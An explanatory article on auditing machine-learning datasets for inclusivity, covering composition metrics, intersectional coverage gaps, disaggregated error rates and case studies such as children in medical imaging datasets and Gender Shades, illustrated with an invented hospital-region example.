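# Auditing datasets for inclusivity

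## What an inclusivity audit asks of a dataset

A dataset audit systematically examines what records a dataset holds, where they came from and what they are fit for. An inclusivity audit checks whether the dataset serves every group in its intended population, meaning the people for whom systems built or tested with the data have to work. This matters because machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A speech recogniser trained mostly on young voices may do badly with old ones, even if nobody intended it. Much of today's practice goes back to 2018. That year, the study Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis software was far less accurate on darker-skinned women, and datasheets, which are structured questionnaires about how a dataset came to exist, were first proposed.

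*The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on verifying AI designs, divides a data audit into profiling, proxy detection and coverage analysis. Profiling tabulates how records are distributed across sensitive attributes such as race or age, and checks whether missing values cluster in some groups. Proxy detection looks for variables that seem unrelated to a sensitive attribute but carry the same information, as a postcode can for race. Coverage analysis compares the data with the people and situations the model will have to handle. Inclusivity audits rely mostly on profiling and coverage analysis. The paper also warns that a model built on incomplete data may generalise poorly even when its developers' own measurements look adequate.

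### Training data and test data

Developers usually split a dataset before building a model. They fit the model to the larger part, the training data, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs closely match the recorded answers. They then run the finished model on the rest, the test data, to estimate how well it will do on new cases. Many also set aside some of the training data as validation data, which they use to choose between candidate versions. Some test sets become public benchmarks that many teams use to compare their models. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction between training and test data. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, training data are used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", while testing data provide "an independent evaluation" before the system reaches the market.

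An auditor can draw up the same table of counts for both parts, but the table means something different in each case.

When training data includes few examples from some part of the population, the model's predictions about that part are less certain and may be worse. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this representation bias. Their example is ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of the images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, and a classifier trained on them did worse on Indian and Pakistani pictures in categories such as "bridegroom" than on North American and Western European ones. The shortage might do little harm if members of a small group closely resemble those of the large group in every respect the model relies on.

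A gap in the test data limits what developers know about a model without changing how well it performs. If a group makes up 5% of a test set, a model can fail on every member of that group and still score 95%. Suresh and Guttag call this evaluation bias. A group missing from the test set produces no bad scores, so the gap is hard to detect, and Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Representation in AI Evaluations* that this makes it the harder of the two problems.

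The two gaps also tend to occur together. A developer who sets aside a random portion of a skewed collection gets a test set with the same skew, so errors on the people the model learned least about also count least in the final score. Bergman and colleagues consider a hate-speech detector for Portuguese, meant for every country where people speak the language. A random scrape of social media would yield mostly Brazilian text. In Brazil "bicha" is a slur, but in Portugal it is an ordinary word for a queue. A detector that learned Brazilian usage could flag someone in Lisbon for complaining about a queue, and a test set from the same scrape would probably not reveal the problem.

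Datasets scraped from the web are common. Bergman and colleagues read 32 papers from the 2022 datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About a third built on or combined existing datasets, nearly as many collected data from the web, and only three explicitly considered groups of people when putting the dataset together.

Training and test data also need different repairs. Developers add or vary training examples and hope that the model improves. In test data, they need enough records from each group to measure its error rate with some confidence, even if the groups' proportions differ from the population's. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) separates coverage (the data include the people and conditions in question) from sufficiency (there are enough of them for a reliable assessment). According to the paper, where either is lacking,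 the auditor should state how this limits the conclusion.

Outsiders can often examine a product but not the data behind it. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022), an audit of datasets from accessibility research, could not include many commercial datasets because companies keep them closed. An auditor might be able to infer who is missing from such data by finding where the product fails, but that requires a test set that includes those people.

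### A hospital region and its records

In an invented hospital region, 60% of people belong to group A, 30% to group B and 10% to group C. Developers there are building a model that predicts an illness from a patient's record. Their dataset has 10,000 records, with 8,000 from A, 1,800 from B and 200 from C. They set aside a random fifth for testing and train the model on the rest.

A *group* is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex, age band, skin tone, language or disability. An *intersectional group* shares two or more, such as women over 70. Bergman and colleagues extend the term "group" to any attribute of the data that is closely associated with a group of people, so a photograph of a street sign or a kitchen can belong to a group even if nobody appears in it. Auditors choose which groups to examine, and the choice depends on the place. For example, the categories used in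 American censuses and discrimination law fit India poorly.

Somebody also has to decide which group each record belongs to. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) therefore first checked whether speakers had supplied their own gender labels, and whether they had picked from fixed categories or answered in their own words. It then calculated the percentage of each dataset that came from speakers with labels beyond the binary.

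The *intended population* of the hospital's dataset is the region's patients, including those who don't appear in its records. Doctors will use the software, but the model has to be accurate for the patients, a point Bergman and colleagues make about a system for reading X-rays. Suresh and Guttag distinguish the *development population*, from which the data came, from the *use population*, to which the model is applied after release. The two may not match. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years earlier.

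The AI Act puts this idea into law. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems must be "sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The earliest of these duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The provider largely defines the intended purpose, in instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and so sets much of the standard for its own audit. A hospital that offered its model for group A alone would face a much easier test than one that offered it to the whole region.

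A group's *share* is the fraction of the dataset's records that come from that group (some papers call this "allocation"). To interpret a share, the auditor compares it with a *reference distribution*, such as the region's census shares or equal shares for all groups.

*Group-level performance* is a model's accuracy or error rate, computed separately for each group, and a *performance gap* is the difference between two groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *disaggregated evaluation* for assessing and reporting performance this way. It calls the idea conceptually simple, though designing such an evaluation takes many choices. One is which measure to use, since two groups can have the same accuracy while one gets far more false alarms.

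The *base rate* is how often the outcome to be predicted occurs within a group. Differences in base rates make performance gaps between groups harder to interpret. If an illness affects 20% of one group and 5% of another, a useless model that always answers "healthy" is right for 80% of the first group and 95% of the second. The fifteen-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor does not generally perform equally well on groups whose data differ, and that using representative data does not remove the performance gap.

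### Inclusivity, diversity and representativeness

Writers on datasets use "inclusivity", "diversity" and "representativeness" loosely, and often as synonyms. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) finds that "diversity" has multiple definitions and that papers do not always make clear which they mean. Inclusivity is how well a dataset serves every group in its intended population. Diversity and representativeness may or may not help with that.

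*Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) uses "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind, such as variety in a collection of bird photographs, and "diversity" for variety in traits tied to social power, such as race and gender. Inclusion is how well a set fits a particular person. In the paper's example, a set of images for "construction worker" is diverse because it shows several genders and skin colours. But the men appear on realistic modern building sites, while the women appear as toys, in clip art or in nostalgic historical images, so a woman would find little in the set that represents her.

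The terms are sometimes reversed. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) computes an "Inclusivity" score for whether all the expected subgroups are present in a dataset, and a separate "Diversity" score for how evenly the intersectional groups of age, gender and race are represented. Being present in a dataset is a much lower bar than being served by it. Group C is present in the hospital's records, but that alone does not show whether the model will work for its members.

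In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) found no generally accepted definition of a representative sample, and contrast two common meanings. A *miniature* reproduces the proportions of the population, which is what good pollsters aim for. *Coverage* requires only that every relevant part of the population appear, in whatever proportion.

A dataset can match the makeup of a population and still not be inclusive. Suresh and Guttag point out that a perfectly representative sample can produce a weaker model for a group that makes up 5% of the population, because 5% of the data may be too little to learn from. A deliberately disproportionate dataset can serve people better. Bergman and colleagues imagine that Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil. A good test set for a hate speech detector might then need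 ten times as many hateful examples from Portugal as from Brazil, although far fewer people live in Portugal.

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of more than two hundred datasets from research on fair algorithms, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found that census offices tend to represent groups in proportion to their share of the population, while makers of evaluation benchmarks tend to represent them equally, which allows statistically sound comparisons between groups. They also caution against equating diversity with fairness. In their judgement, neither more data nor equal performance across groups is enough to ensure fairness.

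### Four views and the questions that divide them

People who agree that datasets should be inclusive disagree about how an auditor could tell. There are four main views:

- A dataset is inclusive when its make-up matches the people it is for, so the auditor should count who is in it and compare the shares with a reference distribution.
- What matters is whether models work, so the auditor should measure performance on each group and look for gaps.
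- Numbers mean little without knowing how the data came about, so the makers of a dataset should document who collected it, from whom and for what purpose.
- Counting people is not including them, and a dataset can pass every one of these checks while the people in it had no say over how others labelled them, whether they took part or who benefits.

Much of the disagreement between counting and testing is about whether a group's share of the data determines how well the model performs on that group. If it reliably did, counting would be an easy substitute for testing. Suresh and Guttag give two invented cases with different outcomes. An engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model gives women lower scores collects more records of women, but nothing changes because the model was trained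 on skewed human ratings.

Counting and testing both depend on being able to measure the groups. A group may have too few records for a stable error rate, or its labels may be missing, wrong, or guessed from photographs by strangers.

A more practical doubt about documentation is whether dataset creators fill in the forms, and whether a completed form helps readers predict how a model will behave.

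The last dispute is over whether any of this applies to web-scale data. The hospital has one record per patient, a group for each record and a region with known proportions. Text scraped from billions of web pages usually has none of these, and the systems trained on it may not be built for any particular population. Bergman and colleagues note that without a clear scope or application, a practitioner cannot know who will be affected, and therefore which people to check for.

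## The view that a dataset should match the people it is for

An auditor who takes this view needs only a record of each person's group and a reference distribution. The audit doesn't require training a model, so it takes few resources and can happen while the makers of the dataset still have time to collect more data.

The best argument for counting is that it reveals when a group is missing from a dataset altogether, which test scores can hide. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) list product failures that they trace to such gaps. A Nikon camera that warned photographers when somebody had blinked mistook many East Asian people's open eyes for closed ones. HP webcams failed to detect black faces. Counting the training images by group could have revealed these problems before customers noticed them.

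A single count of who is in a dataset also applies to every model later built on it. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) notes that most measures of bias apply only to trained models, although developers often start from large public datasets whose origins they know little about. Measuring the dataset itself can help developers decide where it is safe to use and check whether an attempt to rebalance it worked.

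### Ratios, coverage and evenness

Let pᵢ be the share of group i in the dataset and qᵢ its share in the reference distribution. The simplest measure divides one by the other:

ratio = pᵢ / qᵢ

A ratio of 1 means the group's share matches the reference, and a lower ratio means the group has too few records. In the invented hospital region, group A has 80% of the records and 60% of the people, so its ratio is 1.33. Group B has 18% of the records and 30% of the people, for a ratio of 0.60, and group C has 2% of the records and 10% of the people, for a ratio of 0.20. To bring all three ratios to 1 without discarding any records, the hospital would need about 2,200 more records from B and 1,130 more from C.

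Ratios become unwieldy when an audit has hundreds of groups, so auditors often want a single number. One candidate is the coverage of expected groups:

coverage = groups present / groups expected

The hospital scores 3 out of 3, and would get the same score with a single record from C. The auditor also has to write the list of expected groups beforehand, because a list drawn from the dataset always produces full coverage.

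Dominguez-Catena and colleagues borrow further measures from ecology, where researchers have long had to describe how varied a population of plants or animals is. They separate richness (how many groups appear), evenness (how equally the records are spread among them) and dominance (the share of the largest group). Shannon's diversity index combines richness and evenness:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is zero when everybody belongs to one group. With K groups, its maximum is ln K, when all the shares are equal, so dividing H by ln K gives a value from 0 to 1. For the hospital, H is 0.565 and ln 3 is 1.099, which gives 0.51. Ecologists also use e raised to the power H, the "effective number of species". For the hospital this is 1.76, so its three groups are only as varied as 1.76 groups of equal size.

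A dataset that matched the region's population exactly would score 0.82 rather than 1 on the normalised index, because the groups there are unequal in size. Anyone who uses Shannon's index as a target has therefore chosen equal shares as the reference distribution, perhaps without noticing.

Many such measures exist, and an auditor doesn't need all of them. When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied their collection to 20 datasets for recognising facial expressions, they found many of the measures redundant.

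### Total variation and the Global Representativeness Index

Total variation distance compares the whole set of shares with the reference:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For the hospital, this is half the sum of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which is 0.20. A fifth of the records would have to change groups for the dataset to match the region.

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, subtract this distance from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. They designed the index for international opinion surveys but also propose using it to audit machine-learning datasets. On their scale, 0.8 and above is "excellent", 0.6 to 0.8 "good", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and anything lower "poor". The hospital's dataset scores 0.80, which just qualifies as excellent, even though it has only a fifth of the records it should have from C.

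The score is this generous because leaving a group entirely out of a dataset that otherwise matches the population lowers the index only by that group's share of the population. Leaving out a small group therefore lowers it only slightly.

Hadfield and Konya set their bands with much finer divisions in mind. Their most demanding test sorts the world's people into 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, and a sample of 1,000 cannot fill them all. In their simulations, even ideally chosen samples of that size averaged 0.79, so they also report each score as a fraction of the best achievable one. Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 participants per wave, scored between 0.33 and 0.36 over seven waves, about 43% of what was possible. On gender alone, the same survey scored 0.99. The hospital's dataset has 10,000 records and only three groups, so it could score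 1, and an auditor should judge its 0.80 against that.

Survey researchers often correct a skewed sample by weighting, which means counting each person from a scarce group more heavily. Weighting costs precision, and the design effect measures how much:

design effect = Σ qᵢ² / pᵢ

The hospital's design effect is 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.45, so its 10,000 records estimate an average over the whole region about as precisely as 6,900 from a proportional sample would. If the hospital instead had 40% of its records from A, 40% from B and 20% from C, the total variation would still be 0.20, but the design effect would be only 1.18, because too many records from a small group waste some effort, while too few make the weighted results noisy. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no records. Total variation counts having too many records and having too few equally, so Hadfield and Konya recommend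 publishing both measures together.

Their comparison of surveys supports the recommendation. The World Values Survey, which interviews tens of thousands of people per wave in about 40 countries, averages 0.20 on country, gender and age, compared with 0.34 for Global Dialogues. After weighting, though, a wave of the World Values Survey has an effective sample size of about 5,700, and a wave of Global Dialogues about 189. Which survey is better depends on whether the reader cares more about breadth or precision.

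### How the measures disagree

The table shows the measures for the hospital's dataset and for three invented alternatives of the same size. Every value in the Shannon column is divided by ln 3 because the region has three groups.

| Dataset (records from A / B / C) | Ratios for A, B, C | Coverage | Total variation | Normalised Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (8,000 / 1,800 / 200) | 1.33, 0.60, 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
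| Proportional (6,000 / 3,000 / 1,000) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Equal (about 3,333 each) | 0.56, 1.11, 3.33 | 3 of 3 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Without C (7,000 / 3,000 / 0) | 1.17, 1.00, 0.00 | 2 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The last row shows the risk of relying on a single score. A dataset with nobody from C beats the hospital's real one on both total variation and Shannon diversity because it represents B so much better. Only the coverage figure and C's ratio show that a tenth of the region is missing. The equal dataset has the best Shannon score of the four but the worst total variation.

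An auditor who publishes an overall index should therefore publish every group's ratio next to it, or at least the lowest one. The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of formula. If the hospital merged B and C into one category, the combined ratio would be 0.50, and the report would no longer show C's far more serious shortage.

None of these measures can detect an unrepresentative selection within a group. If all 200 of C's records came from one clinic for the elderly, the shares would be the same. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample with a high score on their own index can still mislead if the people in each category are unusual members of it.

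### Gaps in combinations of attributes

A dataset can include plenty of women and plenty of people over 70 but hardly any women over 70. Asudeh and colleagues built a method for finding such gaps. They describe a part of the population by a *pattern*, which gives each attribute either a fixed value or a wildcard that matches anything. With the attributes sex, age band and group, the pattern "female, over 70, any" matches every woman over 70. A pattern is covered if the number of matching records reaches a threshold. The auditor chooses the threshold, and the usual rule of thumb is about 30.

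Each added attribute multiplies the number of patterns. Asudeh and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating software for predicting reoffending. They used two sexes, four age bands, four racial categories and seven marital statuses, which give 224 complete combinations, or 600 patterns counting those with wildcards.

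If a dataset has too few widowed Hispanic people, it must also have too few widowed Hispanic women, so the method reports only the most general gaps and skips everything inside them. This shortens the search, but Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a fast search in every case, because the number of gaps can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

With a threshold of only 10 records, every individual attribute value in COMPAS passed, so a conventional audit that counted people by sex, race and age band separately would have found no gaps. The search found 65 gaps in combinations of attributes, 19 of them involving just two. One was widowed Hispanic people, who had only two records, both of repeat offenders. From those alone, a model might treat all widowed Hispanic defendants as likely to reoffend.

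To see whether such gaps matter, Asudeh and colleagues trained a model on the data without any Hispanic women. The model was right for 76% of people overall, but for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women held out for testing. Twenty people is a small test group, but the problem was not visible in the overall accuracy.

Some gaps are harmless. A dataset doesn't need to include pregnant men, and teenagers with graduate degrees are rare enough to ignore, so someone who knows the subject has to review the list of gaps. Filling all the remaining gaps would often be too expensive. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, the search found several thousand gaps. Asudeh and colleagues suggest filling the broad ones first, such as those defined by at most two attributes. A dataset that lacks black men has a more serious problem than one that lacks single black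 men over 60.

They also compute a list of people to look for, which can be short because one new person can help fill several gaps. For COMPAS, after they ruled out unrealistic combinations, the list had five profiles, including a widowed Hispanic person between 20 and 40.

### When a group goes with a label

A dataset can include each group in the right proportion and still lead a model to learn something false about a group through its labels, the recorded answers that the model learns to predict. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call uneven shares of groups *representational bias* and an association between group and label *stereotypical bias*. Datasets of facial expressions, for example, often contain too many women among the happy faces. A model trained on them can learn to use signs of a person's sex to predict whether that person is happy.

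Cramér's V is a standard measure of such an association. It starts from the number of records that each combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √( χ² / (n × m) )

Here n is the number of records, and m is one less than the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0, for no association, to 1.

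Suppose that 20% of the hospital's records from A and B show the illness, but 60% of those from C do, because people in C reach the hospital only when they are very sick. The overall rate is 20.8%. At that rate, C would have about 42 sick patients, but it has 120. V is still only 0.14, which looks mild, because C supplies too few records to have much effect on a figure for the whole dataset. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues therefore distinguish global measures, such as V, from local ones, which look at one group and one label at a time. By a local measure, C has 2.9 times as many sick patients as expected. A model could learn from these records to suspect illness in C far too often.

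The ratios, the total variation and the Shannon index would not change. *Less can be more* (2024) separated the two problems by creating 88 training datasets of faces, each with one kind of bias or the other. Making one sex scarcer by the same proportion in every facial expression leaves V at zero, however unbalanced the dataset becomes. An audit that measures only shares, or only associations, will miss one of the two kinds of bias.

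A strong association in a dataset can also reflect a real difference between groups. If an illness is three times as common in one group, a dataset that doesn't show this would be inaccurate. The auditor can't tell from the counts alone whether an association is real, and needs outside information, such as a regional health survey.

### Proportional or equal shares

Most of the scores above depend on a reference distribution, and the two usual choices serve different purposes. Proportional shares suit questions about the population as a whole and produce what Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard called a miniature. Hadfield and Konya defend proportional shares as the natural default for research that claims to represent the world, on the principle that each person counts once whatever their nationality. They accept other targets where those suit the purpose better, and suggest that a survey on adapting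 to climate change might give more weight to the most vulnerable countries.

Equal shares suit comparisons between groups, hence their popularity with makers of benchmarks.

The difference is easiest to see in test data. Suppose the hospital's model is right for 95% of patients in A, 90% in B and 70% in C. The same model would score 93.6% on a random fifth of the existing records, 91% on a proportional test set and 85% on an equal test set. The 91% is the accuracy the region's patients would experience on average.

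The equal test set gives the wrong regional average but a much more precise estimate of accuracy for C. With 2,000 test records, it would include 667 people from C, against 200 in a proportional set and 40 in the hospital's actual one. Developers can recover the regional average by multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of the population and adding the results: 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 91. So if the population shares are known, it usually makes more sense to oversample the small groups and weight the results than to keep test data proportional.

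The best mix for training data is harder to determine, because it depends on how much each group's accuracy improves with more examples, and equal shares may not produce equal accuracy. Hadfield and Konya propose a compromise for planning surveys that sets each group's target in proportion to the square root of its population share. In the hospital region, this gives targets of about 47% for A, 33% for B and 19% for C. The existing dataset scores 0.67 against these targets instead of 0.80, because C's target is nearly twice its population share.

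Reference data also go out of date. The religious shares in Hadfield and Konya's index describe the world of 2010. Adult, the dataset that Fabris and colleagues found most often in research on fair algorithms, comes from a US survey of March 1994, so even if it matched the population of that year perfectly, it would be a poor match for today's. An audit that reports a ratio or an index should give the source and year of its reference data.

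### Scores for face and X-ray datasets

Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023), in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, used composition measures to rate 52 face datasets and 8 chest X-ray datasets. They fixed the expected groups at three for sex, six for skin tone, nine for ethnicity and ten for age. For each attribute, they multiplied the coverage of expected groups by a normalised Shannon index to get a score between 0 and 1. They added the four scores, then awarded up to one more point for the source of the labels, with full marks if people had described themselves, for a maximum of 5.

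The 60 datasets had an average score of 0.96. Face datasets averaged 0.90 and X-ray datasets 1.34. The highest score was 2.71, for the face dataset UTKFace, and 91% of the datasets scored 2 or less.

These low scores partly reflect missing labels rather than missing people, because a dataset gets no points for an attribute it doesn't record. VGGFace2, a collection of 3.3 million face images, scored 0 because it has no demographic labels. PPB, the set of parliamentarians' portraits that the Gender Shades study assembled to balance sex and skin tone, scored 1.33. It records only those two attributes, so it could not have scored more than 3. The rating is a better measure of how well outsiders can audit a dataset than of whom the dataset contains.

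Another flaw in the formula is that Mittal and colleagues divide Shannon's index by the logarithm of the number of groups present in the dataset, not the number expected. If the hospital lost all its records from C, its evenness score would rise from 0.51 to 0.69, because the score would then measure balance between only two groups. Multiplying by coverage usually corrects for this, and here the combined score would fall from 0.51 to 0.46. But if the hospital had only 20 records from C to begin with, its combined score would be 0.447, and deleting those records would raise it to 0.459. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of expected groups removes this incentive to delete records.

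Mittal and colleagues assume that a balanced dataset is the fairest one, and call this a simplification. They note that a group whose images are harder to process may need more than an equal share, and that their scores do not account for duplicates. A dataset could reach perfect balance by including the same few faces many times.

### Children in medical imaging datasets

A 2026 audit of medical scans is a clear recent example of what simple counting can achieve. In *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets* (*Nature Health*, 24 April), Hua, Heller and colleagues reviewed 203 public datasets of X-rays, ultrasound and other scans, which researchers use to build and compare software that reads medical images. The team suspected that a lack of public data helps explain why there are relatively few AI studies and approved AI devices for children.

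About a third of the datasets did not record patients' ages. In the 135 datasets with usable ages, children made up 6,026 of 512,608 patients, or 1.2%, according to *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Only five datasets were specifically about children. For every image of a child, there were 128 of adults among X-rays, 298 among MRI scans and 317 among CT scans. Ultrasound was closest to balance, with a ratio of about six to one according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), an account by Cincinnati Children’s, the hospital whose researchers led the study.

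How bad 1.2% looks depends on the reference distribution. Children have about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States, which gives a ratio of 0.29, and are about 22% of the US population, which gives 0.05. The first comparison is fairer for software that reads scans because it accounts for children being scanned less often, though it compares patients from many countries with examinations in one. Children are badly underrepresented by either standard. But with examinations as the reference, the Global Representativeness Index for this two-group split would be 0.97, close to perfect, because children are such a small share of the reference that their near-absence barely lowers the index.

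The team then used cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, to test whether the gap could cause harm. Doctors judge heart size on an X-ray relative to the width of the chest. Healthy children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do, so doctors use a higher cutoff for children. A model that has learned what is normal for adults might mistake a healthy child for a sick one.

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The researchers trained the same type of neural network separately on four large collections of mostly adult chest X-rays, from Vietnam, Spain and the United States. They used adult data to set each model's threshold for flagging an enlarged heart. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children up to age ten from a hospital in Vietnam, and of healthy adults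 who were not in the training data. None of these people had an enlarged heart, so every flag was a false positive.

In all four models, false alarms were most frequent in children under two and became steadily rarer with age. Adjusting for differences in contrast between children's and adults' X-rays did not remove this pattern. One of the models was trained on X-rays of adults in Hanoi, so differences between countries cannot fully explain it.

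The researchers chose a condition for which they had good anatomical reasons to expect errors, so the result doesn't indicate how often adult models fail on children in general. The test included only healthy children, so it measured false alarms and not missed illness. The team also didn't train a model on children for comparison, so it is unclear how many children's X-rays a developer would need to fix the problem. But the count had identified a group on which nobody should have assumed the models worked, and the first test on that group confirmed the concern.

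Counting children was possible only where datasets recorded ages. *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, a poster by Hua, Heller and colleagues on the same project, sorts datasets by whether they give each patient's age, age bands, summary statistics or no age information. The researchers at Cincinnati Children's want dataset makers to publish ages for individual patients where possible, and want developers and hospitals to require evidence from children before clinical use. A review covered in AuntMinnieEurope's August 2026 article *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* also recommends evaluating imaging software separately by age, and warns European radiologists not to assume that tools developed for adults will work safely in children.

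## The view that models should be tested on each group

The shortage of children in medical imaging datasets looked worrying, but researchers had to run models on children's X-rays to learn that it could do harm. Advocates of testing argue that in every audit, a dataset's composition matters only through its effects, so an auditor should measure how well models work for each group and judge the dataset by the results.

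An auditor cannot tell from counts alone how large a shortage is too large. In the hospital region, group C has a fifth of the records its population would warrant, and group B has three fifths. But if only B's patients describe their symptoms differently from A's, a model might do worse on B than on C. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman make a similar complaint about health research in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* They say that many studies call for better representation but don't state what level would reduce the differences in outcomes.

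### Whom to test, and on what

Bergman and colleagues ask the maker of a test set to decide first which groups the system has to work for and what its domain is, meaning the range of situations it has to handle. Vethman and colleagues, who build on this work, describe the second condition as specifying what meaningful performance is in that setting.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads street signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. The relevant groups are the people of those four countries. The domain is every type of sign in each country, and possibly the weather, the lighting and the age of the signs. If the countries light their signs differently, Bergman and colleagues want the test images to show each type of sign lit in the local way. They don't require equal numbers of images per country. Adding a thousand near-identical pictures of British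 stop signs would raise Britain's total but test very little.

A test set can meet one condition and fail the other. CheckList, a tool for testing language software, systematically covers many kinds of sentence, and its makers used it to find faults that earlier tests had missed. Bergman and colleagues praise its coverage of its domain but point out that it works only for English and that its makers never say so. They also argue that developers who decline to choose groups, perhaps to keep a system general, have still made a choice, which anyone can see by looking at who is in the test data.

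### Error rates for each group

The hospital's model can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm about a healthy person or miss an illness in a sick one. The usual measures keep them apart:

false positive rate = false alarms / healthy people

false negative rate = missed cases / sick people

An auditor calculates accuracy and both rates separately for each group. *Worst-group performance* is the result for the group the model serves least well.

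In the table, 2,000 people from the hospital region take the test. Each group's share of the 2,000 matches its share of the population, and a fifth of each group is ill.

| Group | People | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 600 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 200 | 70% | 25% | 50% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 91% | 8.5% | 11% |

A hospital that saw only the bottom row would probably buy the model, even though the model misses half of the sick people in C. A program that called everyone healthy would be right about C more often, at 80%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. For a dangerous but treatable illness, the false negative rate probably matters most, and it differs by 45 points between A and C, compared with 25 for accuracy.

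Overall accuracy can even rise while the model gets worse for one group. If a new version raised accuracy to 97% in A and lowered it to 64% in C, overall accuracy would rise from 91% to 91.6%. A developer can also close the gap by making the model worse for A, so an audit should report the results for every group as well as the gap.

Both error rates depend on a threshold. Most models give each patient a score, and somebody decides how high it must be to count as a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more sick people but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

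### Gender Shades and its error rates

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of this kind and one of the earliest, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They first looked at the face test sets that researchers were using. IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, had 500 people, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. Adience, a benchmark for guessing age and sex, was 86.2% lighter-skinned.

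Researchers could miss a failure on darker-skinned women with either test set, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one, PPB. It has official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards either the darker or the lighter end of the range of skin colour. About 21% of the people in PPB are darker-skinned women, 25% darker-skinned men, 23% lighter-skinned women and 30% lighter-skinned men.

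Three people labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision about skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest and helps doctors judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories change between countries and people of one race can differ widely in skin colour. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly so that a labelling mistake of one step would rarely matter.

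In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. None of the three had published its accuracy on any existing benchmark in its documentation. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong. The last column gives the overall error rate, calculated as if the four groups had appeared in IJB-A's proportions and each program's error rate on each group had stayed the same.

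| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All of PPB | With IJB-A's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

The old mix of faces would have made the error rates of all three programs look less than half as high. Breaking the results down by sex alone, or by skin type alone, would have revealed a problem but understated it. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

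Poor photographs could have explained some of this, because the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were good and whose parliament has members of many skin colours. The pattern persisted, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. The South African sample had only about 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison, but more than 150 darker-skinned women.

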